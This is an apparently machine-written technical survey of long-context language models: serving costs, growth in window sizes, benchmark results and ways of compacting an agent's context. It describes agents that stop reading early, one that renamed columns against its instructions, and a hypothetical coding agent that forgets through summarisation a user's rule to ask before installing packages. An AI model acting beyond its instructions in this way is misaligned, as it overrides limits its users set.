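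Raising the maximum context length from 16,000 to 256,000 tokens multiplied the cost of a generated token by 3.6 for GLM 5.2, 5.6 for Kimi K2.6 and 7 for Qwen 3 Coder Next. Context lengths varied randomly up to each maximum, so these figures compare average contexts of about 8,000 and 128,000 tokens.

Part of the increase comes from reading a larger cache for every token, and the rest comes from having room for fewer requests. A server reads the model's weights once to write the next token for all the requests it is handling, so with fewer requests, each token bears more of the cost of that read. Suppose eight H100s have 480 GB left after loading a model, and the cache takes 0.33 MB per token as in the example. The server can hold about 183 requests of 8,000 tokens, but only 11 of 128,000. If reading memory were the only limit, each token would cost about 16 times as much at 128,000 tokens.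 The measured increases are smaller, probably because these models have more compact caches and some of the work on each token does not depend on the context.

The measurements also give a rough idea of where the length of the context starts to dominate the cost. Assume that the cost per token is a + bL, where L is the maximum length in thousands of tokens. For Qwen 3 Coder Next, the sevenfold increase means that

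a + 256b = 7 × (a + 16b), so a = 24b.

The part that depends on length therefore exceeds the fixed part beyond about 24,000 tokens. The same calculation gives about 36,000 for Kimi K2.6 and 76,000 for GLM 5.2. Each estimate assumes a straight line through two points, and the true curves may not be straight.

The hybrid, Qwen 3 Coder Next, has the steepest increase even though only a quarter of its layers keep a growing cache. This is probably because it uses only 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters for each token. Each token therefore takes very little processing in a short context, and the cache accounts for a larger share of the total as it grows. The ratio does not mean that its tokens take a lot of processing in absolute terms.

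On a DGX Spark, a small Nvidia computer for running models locally, the time per token only about doubled for several models over the context lengths tested. The machine handled one request at a time, so a long context could not reduce the number of requests processed together. This suggests that much of the increase on large servers occurs because long contexts leave room for fewer simultaneous requests, although the two experiments used mostly different models.

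Users rarely notice the difference because providers usually charge the same price per token regardless of context length. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is an exception, as its standard price applies only up to 272,000 tokens, about a quarter of its window. Outsiders cannot run the same measurements on closed models such as Sol. Belcak and colleagues did not test DeepSeek's models, so it is unclear how far V4.1-Flash's nearly constant computation keeps its cost constant.

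Reading also costs money, and agents read far more than they write. *Analytic next-to-leading-order helicity cross sections for vector-boson production at finite transverse momentum* (2026) reports that Claude models read about 18 billion tokens and wrote about 34 million during a two-month physics calculation. If each of the roughly 64,000 messages was a single call, the average context was about 280,000 tokens, well into the range where Belcak and colleagues measured higher costs. Caches supplied 97% of the input, which reduced the list price from roughly $100,000 to about $18,000.

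V4.1-Flash nearly halves the computation for input that no stored cache covers. In most models, every input token passes through all the layers, because each layer computes its own cache entries. In V4.1-Flash, the upper 20 layers take most of their cache from the output of the lower 20, so most input tokens can skip the upper half. DeepSeek also made stored caches cheaper by reducing the part it keeps on disk or in ordinary memory to about an eighth of what the previous Flash model needed.

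### The record of window sizes

Rickard's *The Context Length Observation* traces OpenAI's context windows from 512 tokens in 2018 to 128,000 in 2023, an increase of about threefold a year. Epoch AI collected the window sizes of 123 models that many developers released between May 2023 and June 2025. The figures for 2026 below come from DeepSeek's reports and from a list by Belcak and colleagues.

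| Release | Model | Window (tokens) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | GPT-1 | 512 | Rickard |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 2,048 | Rickard |
| June 2023 | GPT-4 | 32,000 | Epoch AI |
| November 2023 | Claude 2.1 | 200,000 | Epoch AI |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2 million | Epoch AI |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout | 10 million | Epoch AI |
| June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 million | Epoch AI |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V4 | 1 million | *DeepSeek-V4* |
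| 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.05 million | Belcak and colleagues |
| September 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 million | Belcak and colleagues |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1 million | *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* |

Epoch AI used this collection to estimate that windows grow 30-fold each year, with a 90% confidence interval of 10-fold to 50-fold. It selected the models whose windows were among the ten longest at release and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of window size over time.

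The trend did not continue. At 30-fold growth a year, a 1-million-token window in June 2025 would have become one of about 70 million tokens by September 2026 (30^1.25 ≈ 70), and even 10-fold growth would have produced one of 18 million. The largest window that Belcak and colleagues list is 1.05 million tokens. They list representative models and did not search for the longest window, but they would have been unlikely to miss a leading model with a window of tens of millions of tokens.

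Epoch AI's data already showed signs of a slowdown. The longest window in its table grew about 62-fold in the 11 months from GPT-4 to Gemini 1.5 Pro, then fivefold in the next 11 months. The second increase depends entirely on Llama 4 Scout. Epoch AI estimates that this model's accuracy on two long-context tests would drop to 80% at an average of 464 tokens. Fitting one line to the whole period averaged the rapid early growth with the start of a plateau.

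Since then, other developers have caught up with the early leaders. DeepSeek's window grew from 128,000 tokens in May 2024 to 1 million in 2026, a little less than threefold a year. Some models still have much shorter windows. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had the same 200,000-token window as Claude 2.1 two years earlier, and Kimi K2.6 and Gemma 4 31B have windows of about 256,000 tokens.

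Cost kept Google from releasing its 10-million-token Gemini 1.5 Pro. It is also a plausible reason for the plateau near 1 million tokens, though the evidence for this is indirect. OpenAI's price limit for GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that very long contexts are still expensive to serve. DeepSeek cut its cache to a quarter of its previous size between V4-Flash and V4.1-Flash but left the window at 1 million tokens, which suggests that it valued cheaper contexts more than longer ones.

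Memory alone cannot explain that choice, because at 890 bytes per token the main cache for 10 million tokens would take only 8.9 GB. A longer window would also require more training and testing on very long texts, and users may gain little from the extra length. Belcak and colleagues argue that agents can complete most long tasks with contexts of 50,000 tokens or fewer.

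## How much of a long context models can use

A model that accepts 1 million tokens may still overlook or misread much of what they contain. Its usable context is the length of text up to which it still performs a given task well. Testers measure this by choosing a task and a passing score, then adding text around the relevant information until the model's score falls below the passing score. They have not agreed on a standard passing score, and a model's usable context can be much longer for one task than for another.

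Suppose a building firm gives a model a year of its emails, 900,000 tokens in all, and asks four questions:

- *What is the code for the site gate?* One email contains the sentence "The gate code is 4471", and the model only has to find it.
- *What price did we offer in our fifth quote to the school?* The firm sent the school eight very similar quotes, so the model has to tell them apart and put them in order.
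- *Who should avoid the bread at Friday's lunch?* The only relevant email mentions that Marta has coeliac disease. It shares no important word with the question, so the model has to match the two by meaning.
- *If the roof is late, which other jobs have to move?* One email mentions that the plasterers can't start before the roof is on, another that the painters follow the plasterers, and so on. The model has to find each link before it can look for the next.

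### Finding one passage

In the needle-in-a-haystack test, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023, the tester inserts one sentence (the needle) at a chosen depth in a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and asks the model about it. RULER, from 2024, added other types of needle and more artificial tasks. Finding a needle is easier than most real reading. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) points out that the needle is easier to retrieve because it has nothing to do with the text around it. Later tests, which *VTCBench* (2025) summarises, added more needles, distracting text and facts that the model has to link.

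In NoLiMa (2025, short for "no literal matching"), models can't find the answer by matching words in the question to words in the text. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), a character named Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the model has to identify which character has been to Dresden. To answer, it has to use the fact that the opera house is in Dresden, which the text doesn't state.

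*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports results for the same small open-weight models on both tests. On a RULER question-answering task, Qwen2.5-7B scored 86.4% at 4,000 tokens and 77.0% at 32,000. On NoLiMa, its score fell from 36.7% to 17.2% over the same range. If usable context is the longest tested length at which a model keeps at least 85% of its 4,000-token score, Qwen2.5-7B can use 32,000 tokens on the RULER task and 8,000 on NoLiMa. For Qwen3-4B, the figures are 32,000 and 4,000. These figures are rough because each tested length is double the one before. Larger models would probably do better.

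*Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025), a report from the company Chroma, gave the decline its popular name. It tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. These included copying out a text, according to a summary in ZenML's *Context Rot*. The size of the effect depended on how closely the needle resembled the question, whether the text contained distracting passages and how the haystack was organised. Chroma benefits from this finding because it sells retrieval software, which picks out relevant passages so that a model can read less. But tests by people with no such product show the same pattern.

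### Similar items and scattered facts

MRCR, a test that OpenAI publishes, resembles the question about the fifth quote. The model is given a long conversation in which a user makes the same request several times, such as for a poem about a certain topic, and has to reproduce the second or fourth of those poems. The hardest version has eight identical requests. The score measures how closely the answer matches the correct text, so it is not the share of questions a model gets right.

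Most published scores come from developers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), which describes the model's abilities and risks, reports the company's own scores and competitors' results from the independent site Context Arena. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* covers OpenAI's two most recent flagship models. Three other sources are less direct: *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a survey on a personal website; an allthings.how article about the system card for Claude Opus 4.7; and the online leaderboard *Mrcr V2 8 Needle 512k 1m*.

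MRCR scores with eight identical requests, in per cent, by length of the prompt in tokens:

| Model | Year | 128,000–256,000 | 256,000–512,000 | 512,000–1 million | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | 10.8 | – | 18.5 | Anthropic |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | 45.4 | – | 24.5 | Anthropic |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2025 | 58.5 | – | 32.6 | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | 63.9 | – | – | Anthropic |
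| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 91.9 | – | 78.3 | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | – | – | 36.6 | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2026 | 59.2 | – | 32.2 | allthings.how |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | – | 91.5 | 73.8 | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | – | 100.0 | 96.3 | OpenAI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2026 | – | – | 98.1 | *Mrcr V2 8 Needle 512k 1m* |

The best 2025 model in the table scored 32.6% on the longest prompts, and within a year GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%. The best models' scores also now fall less as prompts get longer. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell by almost half between the shortest and longest prompts in the table, while Astra's fell by less than 4 points between the two longest groups. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, suggested that OpenAI may have overcome one of the lasting problems with long contexts. If so, this applies only to the strongest models, since the smaller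 GPT-5.6 Luna scored 41.3% on the longest prompts.

MRCR also measures just one skill. Claude Opus 4.7 scored less than half as much as its predecessor on MRCR's longest prompts, but it did much better on GraphWalks, another OpenAI test. GraphWalks resembles the question about the late roof. It fills the context with a list of links showing which node points to which in a network of nodes with meaningless names. In the "parents" task, the model must name every node that points to a given one. In the breadth-first search task, it must follow the links from a starting node and name all the nodes exactly N steps away.

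The score, called F1, combines the share of the model's answers that are correct (precision) with the share of the correct nodes that it found (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If four nodes are correct and the model returns five nodes, including three of the correct ones, its precision is 0.6, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 score is 0.67.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 gives separate results for problems of about 256,000 tokens and about 1 million. The February card had combined 100 problems of each length into one average. On breadth-first search, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 25.6% overall and 44.9% on the shorter problems, so it must have scored about 2 × 25.6 − 44.9 = 6.3% on the longer ones. The same calculation for Claude Opus 4.6 gives 16.3%, which matches the figure Anthropic later published.

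| Model | Search, 256,000 | Search, 1 million | Parents, 256,000 | Parents, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.9 | 6.3 (calculated) | 81.0 | 19.4 (calculated) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.1 | 16.3 | 95.4 | 48.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.9 | 40.3 | 93.6 | 56.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.7 | 45.4 | 90.1 | 58.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 | 99.3 | 83.3 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored about a seventh as high on search problems of 1 million tokens as on those of 256,000. Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, kept about four fifths of its score. Opus 4.8 still lost 16 to 18 points on both GraphWalks tasks, so reasoning over scattered facts remains harder at the longer length. Anthropic used an internal setting for the longest problems because they slightly exceed the limit for its customers. OpenAI's announcement of Astra has no GraphWalks scores, so it is unclear whether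 Astra's near-perfect MRCR result extends to this kind of task.

### Why longer contexts lead to mistakes

One proposed cause follows from the way attention works. The weights that a query gives to all the tokens add up to 1, so every added token takes some weight from the others. Suppose one relevant token has a score of 10 and every other token has a score of 0. In a text of n tokens, the relevant one then receives a weight of

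e^10 / (e^10 + n − 1),

which is 85% for 4,000 tokens but only 2% for 1 million. To get back to 85%, it would need a score of about 15.5. Real models have many attention heads and can learn to separate scores more sharply, so the calculation shows a tendency and does not predict how often a model fails.

Experiments confirm that context length itself hurts performance, but they don't show that diluted attention is the cause. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that models do worse with longer inputs even when they retrieve the relevant information perfectly. Similarly, smaller models' performance on Sinha and colleagues' adding task declined even with an error-free history.

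Position encoding accounts for some errors too. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* adjusts the rotary encoding to suit the question. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score from 36.7% to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens and from 17.2% to 29.1% at 32,000. The adjusted model still lost about half its score between those lengths, as the original did, so the change did little to reduce the decline.

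Near-matches lower performance more than unrelated text does. In the example above, ten tokens with a score of 9 would together get 3.7 times as much weight as the relevant token, about as much as 81,000 tokens with a score of 0. *UNREAL* (2026) tested this on NoLiMa by always including the passage with the answer and varying the other passages. Passages that a search had picked as similar to the question lowered the NoLiMa score more than random ones did, and the gap grew with the number of passages. Because both versions had the same number of passages, length cannot explain the difference. Near-matches are probably the best-supported cause, and they matter in practice because a year of one firm's emails contains far more of them than a random haystack.

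A shortage of training texts in which the end depends on details from hundreds of thousands of tokens earlier may also contribute. Such texts are presumably much rarer than short ones. The evidence is indirect. Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 both accept 1 million tokens, but the newer model scored four times as high on the longest breadth-first searches. Better training on long texts could explain the difference, but so could a stronger model overall, and Anthropic describes its training data only in general terms.

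Finally, a model's earlier mistakes in the context can lead it to make new ones. Sinha and colleagues found this effect, called self-conditioning, in models without written reasoning. It could affect an agent that has been working for hundreds of steps, but it cannot explain low scores on MRCR or GraphWalks, where the model answers one question and has made no earlier mistakes.

### When an agent's context grows

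All of these tests give the model its whole text at once. An agent has to decide what to read, so a model that scores well on them may not do as well as an agent. Claude Opus 4.7's MRCR scores fell sharply, but allthings.how reports that its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, rose from 80.8% to 87.6%. MRCR evidently did not track the model's ability as a coding agent. Many of those repairs may fit in a short context, though, so the result does not show that long-context skills are irrelevant.

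Anthropic has since changed its approach. The long-context section of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 contains only ProgramBench, in which an agent must rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation. Anthropic argues this is closer to practical use. Claude Opus 5 passed 83% of the hidden tests after one episode of up to 1 million tokens, and 93% after five episodes that each began with an empty context and the code written so far. However, ProgramBench does not compare the same task at different context lengths, so it can't show how many failures a long context caused.

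*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) adapts 15 office and data tasks, such as collecting exam dates from a course website and emails into a spreadsheet. The researchers keep the agent's instructions the same but vary how much information the simulated website, inbox or database contains. They measure this amount by running a script that makes the tool calls needed to read everything relevant, then counting the tokens returned. They tested seven sizes from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, with 75 test cases at each size, and counted a case as a success only if the agent left the environment in the correct final state.

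Success rates in per cent, by the amount of information in the environment:

| Model | Context window | 8,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200,000 | 96.0 | 84.0 | 65.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 (medium effort) | 400,000 | 72.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.05 million | 64.0 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 130,000 | 78.7 | 61.3 | 45.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |
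| MiniMax-M2.1 | 200,000 | 69.3 | 42.7 | 28.0 | 20.0 | 5.3 |
| GLM-4.7 | 200,000 | 76.0 | 42.7 | 28.0 | 10.7 | 5.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 260,000 | 74.7 | 38.7 | 25.3 | 8.0 | 2.7 |

Some agents filled their context windows. When the environment contained 128,000 tokens, Claude Opus 4.5 used an average of 433,000 tokens per attempt, more than twice its window. The harness cut the oldest material and the agent had to repeat tool calls to recover it, so a larger window might well have helped.

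Gemini 3 Flash's attempts averaged 101,000 tokens, only about a tenth of its window, yet it succeeded just a third as often as in the smallest environment. It also processed fewer tokens than the environment contained, so in many cases it probably stopped before it had read everything. Zeng and colleagues observed this in most models, whose attempts hardly got longer as the environments grew beyond 96,000 tokens. In one case, an agent looking for certain products in a shop fetched the first 100, found no match and stopped, although the shop had more than 200. MRCR and GraphWalks cannot detect this failure because they supply all the information in the prompt.

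Other failures look more like the ones in those tests. One agent correctly read a machine's vibration value as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46. Another renamed the columns in a file, which its instructions prohibited.

In LOCA-bench, larger environments give the agent more work under the same instructions. An environment with more courses has more exams to enter, and each is another chance to make a mistake. If work and risk grew in proportion to the environment, Claude Opus 4.5's score would fall from 96% at 8,000 tokens to 0.96^16 ≈ 52% at 128,000. The measured score was 34%, so extra work could account for much of the decline. For GPT-5.2, the same formula predicts less than 1%, but the agent scored 38.7%, probably because it failed a few hard tasks at every size and remained fairly reliable on the rest. LOCA-bench shows that agents do worse in larger environments, but it does not separate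 the effect of a longer context from that of a longer job. All seven models tested date from 2025, before most of the gains on MRCR and GraphWalks, so current models would probably decline less.

In a further experiment, Zeng and colleagues kept the environment at 128,000 tokens but let the models write code that called the tools and returned only the final result, so less text entered the context. Success rates rose from 38.7% to 49.3% for GPT-5.2 and from 21.3% to 30.7% for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.2's average attempt shrank from 141,000 tokens to 102,000. The shorter context may explain part of the gain, but the code also fetched every page of a long list automatically, which prevents the mistake of stopping after the first 100 products.

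## Compressing and editing the context during a task

When an agent's context is nearly full, the harness has to remove something before the agent can continue. Compaction replaces part of the context with a shorter version. The main risk, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out, is that anything the shorter version leaves out does not reach the model in later steps. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues report in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) that harnesses typically compact when the context fills 90% to 95% of the window. Some do it much earlier because models tend to perform worse with long contexts.

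### Four ways to make room

The simplest method deletes old tool results. Salle and colleagues built a version into OpenCode, an open-source harness for coding agents. After each of the agent's turns, the harness does the following:

1. It goes backwards through the history and keeps the most recent tool results, up to 40,000 tokens in total.
2. It replaces every older result with a short placeholder. The name of the tool and the agent's request stay in place.
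3. It makes these changes only if they free at least 20,000 tokens.

The third step probably has a minimum because each edit invalidates part of the stored key-value cache. The method needs no extra model call, and the agent can still see which files it opened, so it can reopen them. However, the agent's own messages still accumulate, so harnesses usually combine this method with the next one.

The most common method is to summarise the history and restart from the summary. *Slipstream* (2026) describes the usual sequence: the agent pauses, a model writes a summary to replace the old context, and the agent resumes. In OpenCode, the new context contains the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that a harness that waits until the window is full leaves the agent working with outdated and mistaken material, while one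 that summarises at fixed intervals may interrupt a sub-task and discard details the agent still needs. The paper's system lets the model choose when to summarise.

Folding compacts the context at the end of each sub-task. In Context-Folding, which Weiwei Sun and colleagues proposed in 2025, the agent opens a branch for a sub-task, such as finding which function makes a program slow. The search may take 30 steps and 60,000 tokens. When the branch ends, the harness removes those steps and leaves a short record, perhaps "the delay comes from the price lookup in orders.py". The agent then continues from the point where it branched off.

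The fourth method keeps the full history outside the prompt. In Recursive Language Models, which Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab introduced in 2025, the harness loads a long input into a programming environment as a variable. The model writes code to inspect parts of the input and can call itself on those parts.

Scroll, a system from Alibaba, applies this idea to an agent's growing history. Lin, Ang and colleagues (2026), in *Context as an Environment*, describe how it works. The harness saves every message and tool result in a permanent log and gives each entry a number. A Python program keeps running between the model's calls and holds data in variables. To use old information, the model writes code that

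1. searches the log for keywords,
2. loads the matching entries in full,
3. filters, compares or adds up their contents, and
4. prints the part the model wants to read.

Only the printed text enters the context. When the context exceeds its size limit, the harness first replaces old tool results with their entry numbers. If that doesn't free enough space, it replaces whole stretches of the history with short headlines that the model wrote along the way. Each headline includes the numbers of the entries it covers. The harness merges older headlines into broader ones to keep this index small.

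*LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (Xu, Li and Zhang, 2026) describes VISTA, which gives the model more direct control over its context. VISTA divides the context into numbered blocks and shows the model a dashboard with each block's size and age, along with the remaining budget. The model can archive a block, which moves the exact text to a file and leaves a short summary and the file's location in its place. The model can read the file later. If the context is over budget, the harness disables all other tools until the model has made room.

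### A coding task through two compactions

Suppose a user asks an agent to make an online shop's search page load in under half a second. The user also tells the agent not to change the database structure and to ask before installing any new package. The context window holds 200,000 tokens, and the harness summarises the context when it reaches 180,000 tokens. The system prompt and the request take up 4,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000, so the first summary comes after 88 steps.

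By then, the agent has cut the loading time from 2.1 seconds to 0.9. It also tried storing search results for reuse, but gave up because different customers see different prices. Its summary gives the target, the files it changed, the current loading time and the next step. The summary mentions the database rule and records that storing results "did not work", but not why. It leaves out the rule about packages.

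The new context starts at about 8,000 tokens, so the second compaction comes 86 steps later. The model then summarizes the first summary and the steps since. It no longer has the user's original request, so it cannot restore the missing rule. The second summary also omits the database rule and the failed attempt.

| Information | After the first summary | After the second | Can the agent recover it? |
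|---|---|---|---|
| Target of half a second | Kept | Kept | Not needed |
| Changes to the code | File names only | File names only | Yes, by reading the files |
| Time each function takes | Lost | Lost | Yes, by measuring again |
| Why storing results failed | Lost | Lost | Perhaps by repeating the attempt |
| Do not change the database structure | Kept | Lost | No |
| Ask before installing packages | Lost | Lost | No |

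The page takes 0.6 seconds to load, so the agent may now install a caching package without asking and store search results again. Its tests might still pass if all the test customers see the same prices.

A better summary would have kept both rules, but no summary can keep every detail that might matter later. Xu and colleagues prove this for a simple case. Suppose a history consists of N unrelated blocks of k random bits each, and the agent has to compress it into B bits before it learns which block it will need. Then

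probability of reproducing the block exactly ≤ B / (N × k) + 1 / k.

With 100 blocks of 1,000 bits and a summary of 10,000 bits, the probability is at most 10.1%. Real histories are much more predictable than random bits, and a model can often guess what will matter, so real summaries do far better. An agent that can reload the original block avoids this limit if it knows which block to load.

### Products and training

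Both OpenAI and Anthropic document compaction for developers who build agents on their models, and Salle and colleagues cite both companies as examples of replacing the history with a summary by default. According to Salle and colleagues, who consulted the documentation in September 2026, Anthropic offers three operations that run on its servers: summarising the context, clearing old tool results and clearing old reasoning. Anthropic reported that clearing tool results improved its agents' performance on a search test by 29%, but the test is internal, so outsiders cannot check the figure.

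Developers have also begun to train models for compaction. OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 as its first model trained to work across several context windows through compaction, and reported that it had worked on single tasks for more than 24 hours in internal tests. Cursor includes summarization in its Composer model's reinforcement learning, so the model learns to continue from summaries it wrote itself.

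Xu and colleagues describe one such training method in detail. It teaches a model when to archive blocks and when to read them back. The model attempts the same task several times, and the benchmark's scoring program gives each attempt a reward R between 0 and 1. The training process then applies a penalty Q, which is zero or negative, to the tokens the model wrote in particular situations:

- If the context fills a share p of the budget, the penalty is −max(0, (p − 0.8) / 0.2). It starts at 80% full and reaches −0.5 at 90%.
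- A context operation that fails or changes nothing costs 1.
- Archiving a block and restoring it straight away costs 0.2.

The strength of the training signal for each token is

A = (R + Q, limited to between 0 and 1, minus the average R) / standard deviation of R.

A positive A makes the model more likely to write that token in the same situation, and a negative A makes it less likely. If two of four attempts succeed (R = 1) and two fail (R = 0), the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5. In a successful attempt, a token with no penalty then gets an A of +1, a token written with the context 90% full gets 0, and a token in a failed context operation gets −1. Every token in the unsuccessful attempts also gets −1, with or without a penalty, because R + Q cannot fall below 0.

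The method does not reward the model for archiving often or for keeping its context short, because either reward would encourage it to archive everything. Training also evaluates each token using only the context that was visible when the model wrote it. If training used the full transcript, the model would learn to act on information it will not have.

Xu and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B, a small model, on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of searching a fixed collection of documents. The model scored 13.3% without VISTA, 20.0% with it and 31.3% after training on the same kind of task. Little of what the model learned about managing its context carried over from a different kind of task. When it was trained on GAIA's general questions instead, it scored 21.3% on BrowseComp-Plus, 1.3 points more than with VISTA and no training.

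### How the methods compare

Xu and colleagues also compared VISTA with other methods, using Gemini 3 Flash on LOCA-bench and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on BrowseComp-Plus, without training either model further. The LOCA-bench column below covers environments of 128,000 tokens, with a context budget of the same size.

| Method | LOCA-bench (%) | BrowseComp-Plus (%) | GAIA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent loop | 22.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 |
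| Clearing tool results | 26.7 | 42.7 | 65.5 |
| Summarising (SLIM) | 29.3 | 49.3 | 67.9 |
| Context-Folding | 34.7 | 43.3 | 64.8 |
| Automatic archive with recovery | 44.0 | 45.3 | 63.6 |
| Claude Code's harness | 42.7 | 52.0 | 73.9 |
| VISTA | 50.7 | 58.0 | 73.3 |

Every method beat the ordinary loop on LOCA-bench, and those that kept the original text did best. The lead over automatic archiving was only five tasks out of 75, which could be chance. On BrowseComp-Plus, the researchers deliberately limited the window to 12,000 tokens, less than an agent typically reads before it finds the decisive document. An agent with a normal window would gain less. The comparison may also understate how well folding works, because folding's designers trained models to fold and the models tested here had no such training.

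Removing the dashboard from VISTA hurt its performance more than removing recovery. It solved 37.3% of the LOCA-bench tasks without the dashboard and 45.3% without recovery. Without the dashboard, the agents archived material 255 times but read from the archive only 57 times, whereas with the full system they archived 69 times and read from the archive 105 times. When four models estimated the total size of their own context without the dashboard, their typical errors ranged from 43% to 84%.

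Reading fewer tokens did not reduce costs proportionally. VISTA read 2.8 million tokens per LOCA-bench task and Claude Code's harness read 7.1 million, but they cost $0.93 and $1.05 respectively. Because VISTA edited the context, caches covered only 56% of its input, compared with 93% for Claude Code's harness.

Lin and colleagues compared Scroll with three other methods on the same benchmark, using Qwen3.8-Max and the same tools for all four. Each agent attempted each task once.

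| Method | 128,000 tokens (%) | 256,000 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 86.7 | 65.3 |
| Removing old history, with a recall tool | 88.0 | 66.7 |
| Calling tools through code (CodeAct) | 89.3 | 85.3 |
| Scroll | 89.3 | 86.7 |

Scroll solved 16 more tasks than the summarising agent in the larger environments, but only one more than CodeAct. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from processing tool results in code, so that they never fill the context. Scroll's permanent log and index added little here. Adding a recall tool on its own also led to only one more solved task.

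The paper's headline claim is that Scroll beats the best published agent by 37.4 points, but that agent uses a different model, MiniMax M3. The choice of model greatly affects the results. With the older Qwen3.7-Max, Scroll solved 60.0% of the tasks in the larger environments, fewer than the summarising agent solved with Qwen3.8-Max.

The log helped far more with questions about a conversation of 10 million tokens. Scroll scored 73.1 on that test, but only 19.9 when Lin and colleagues replaced the log with summaries. The summaries failed mainly when an answer required exact past values. But on overview questions, a rival system that prepared condensed notes in advance scored 91.9, compared with 70.5 for Scroll.

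Another approach replaces the history with an explicit belief state, a structured record of what the agent currently takes to be true. *Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called PoS. After each step, the model updates a list of relevant objects, their conditions and relationships, along with what it still has to find out and do. A second component checks the update for contradictions, such as a microwave that is both open and closed. The system also detects when the agent is going in circles and prompts it to try something else.

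PoS beat all five alternatives on four benchmarks with three models. On LOCA-bench, it raised the average success rate across all seven environment sizes from 43.6% with the raw history to 56.4% for Qwen3.7-Plus, from 69.7% to 74.3% for Kimi-K3, and from 62.9% to 70.9% for GLM-5.3. Without the consistency check, the averages were 44.6%, 67.4% and 62.7%, about the same as with the raw history, so the record apparently helped little unless it was checked.

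All this checking uses many tokens. On a test of diagnosing faults in computer systems, PoS raised Qwen3.7-Plus's accuracy from 24.3% to 38.8% but used 1.8 million tokens per case, five times the raw-history agent's 356,000. Using more tokens can improve results by itself, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the belief state.

*Plans Fade Fast* (Mehta and Datta, 2026; earlier titled *Plans Don't Persist*) tested whether keeping an agent's plan helps when most of its history is removed, using Llama-3.1-70B on simulated household tasks. The agent succeeded in 56.7% of runs with its full history, but in only 22.0% when the harness kept just the system prompt and the four most recent messages. Keeping the plan as well did not help, with success at 20.7%. The agent had presumably lost its observations, such as which cupboards it had already searched. Mehta and Datta call these results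 descriptive because they no longer have the results for individual tasks and the context budgets differed. The model is also from 2024.

The same paper measured how much the plan affects the model's internal state. The researchers replayed each run with and without the exchange containing the plan and compared the model's internal states just before each action. The difference was 0.45 at the first action after the plan and 0.11 at the second, on a scale where 0 means the two states point in the same direction. Later text may repeat parts of the plan, so the smaller difference does not show that the agent had stopped using it.

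Simple summaries look more effective on longer coding and research tasks. Salle and colleagues compared five methods of managing context inside OpenCode on three demanding benchmarks, in which agents reproduce research papers, rebuild programs or train small models. No method clearly beat ordinary summarising, and saving the complete history to a file did not help. GPT-5.4's performance did not decline even in runs with 16 or more compactions.

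Some models were more sensitive to how the context was compacted. On the paper-reproduction test, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 when the harness compacted at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 when it compacted at 260,000. When a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6's hardly changed. These figures are rough because the test used only three papers, with two runs of each.

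*CompAct-Bench* (2026) found much larger losses. It takes search, coding and office tasks that an agent reliably solves and has a model compress the agent's context to a tenth of its size partway through. The agent then completed between 46.0% and 68.5% of the tasks, depending on which model compressed the context.

The difference probably depends on what the agent can look up again. In Salle and colleagues' benchmarks, the goal never changes and the agent's work stays on disk, so the agent can reread its files to recover most of what a summary omits. They note that an agent relying on summaries scored 70.5 on BrowseComp-Plus but 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, where the answer depends on almost every line of the input. Compaction can therefore let an agent work much longer on a software task, but a task that depends on many scattered details may fail at the first summary.

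### Instructions that disappear

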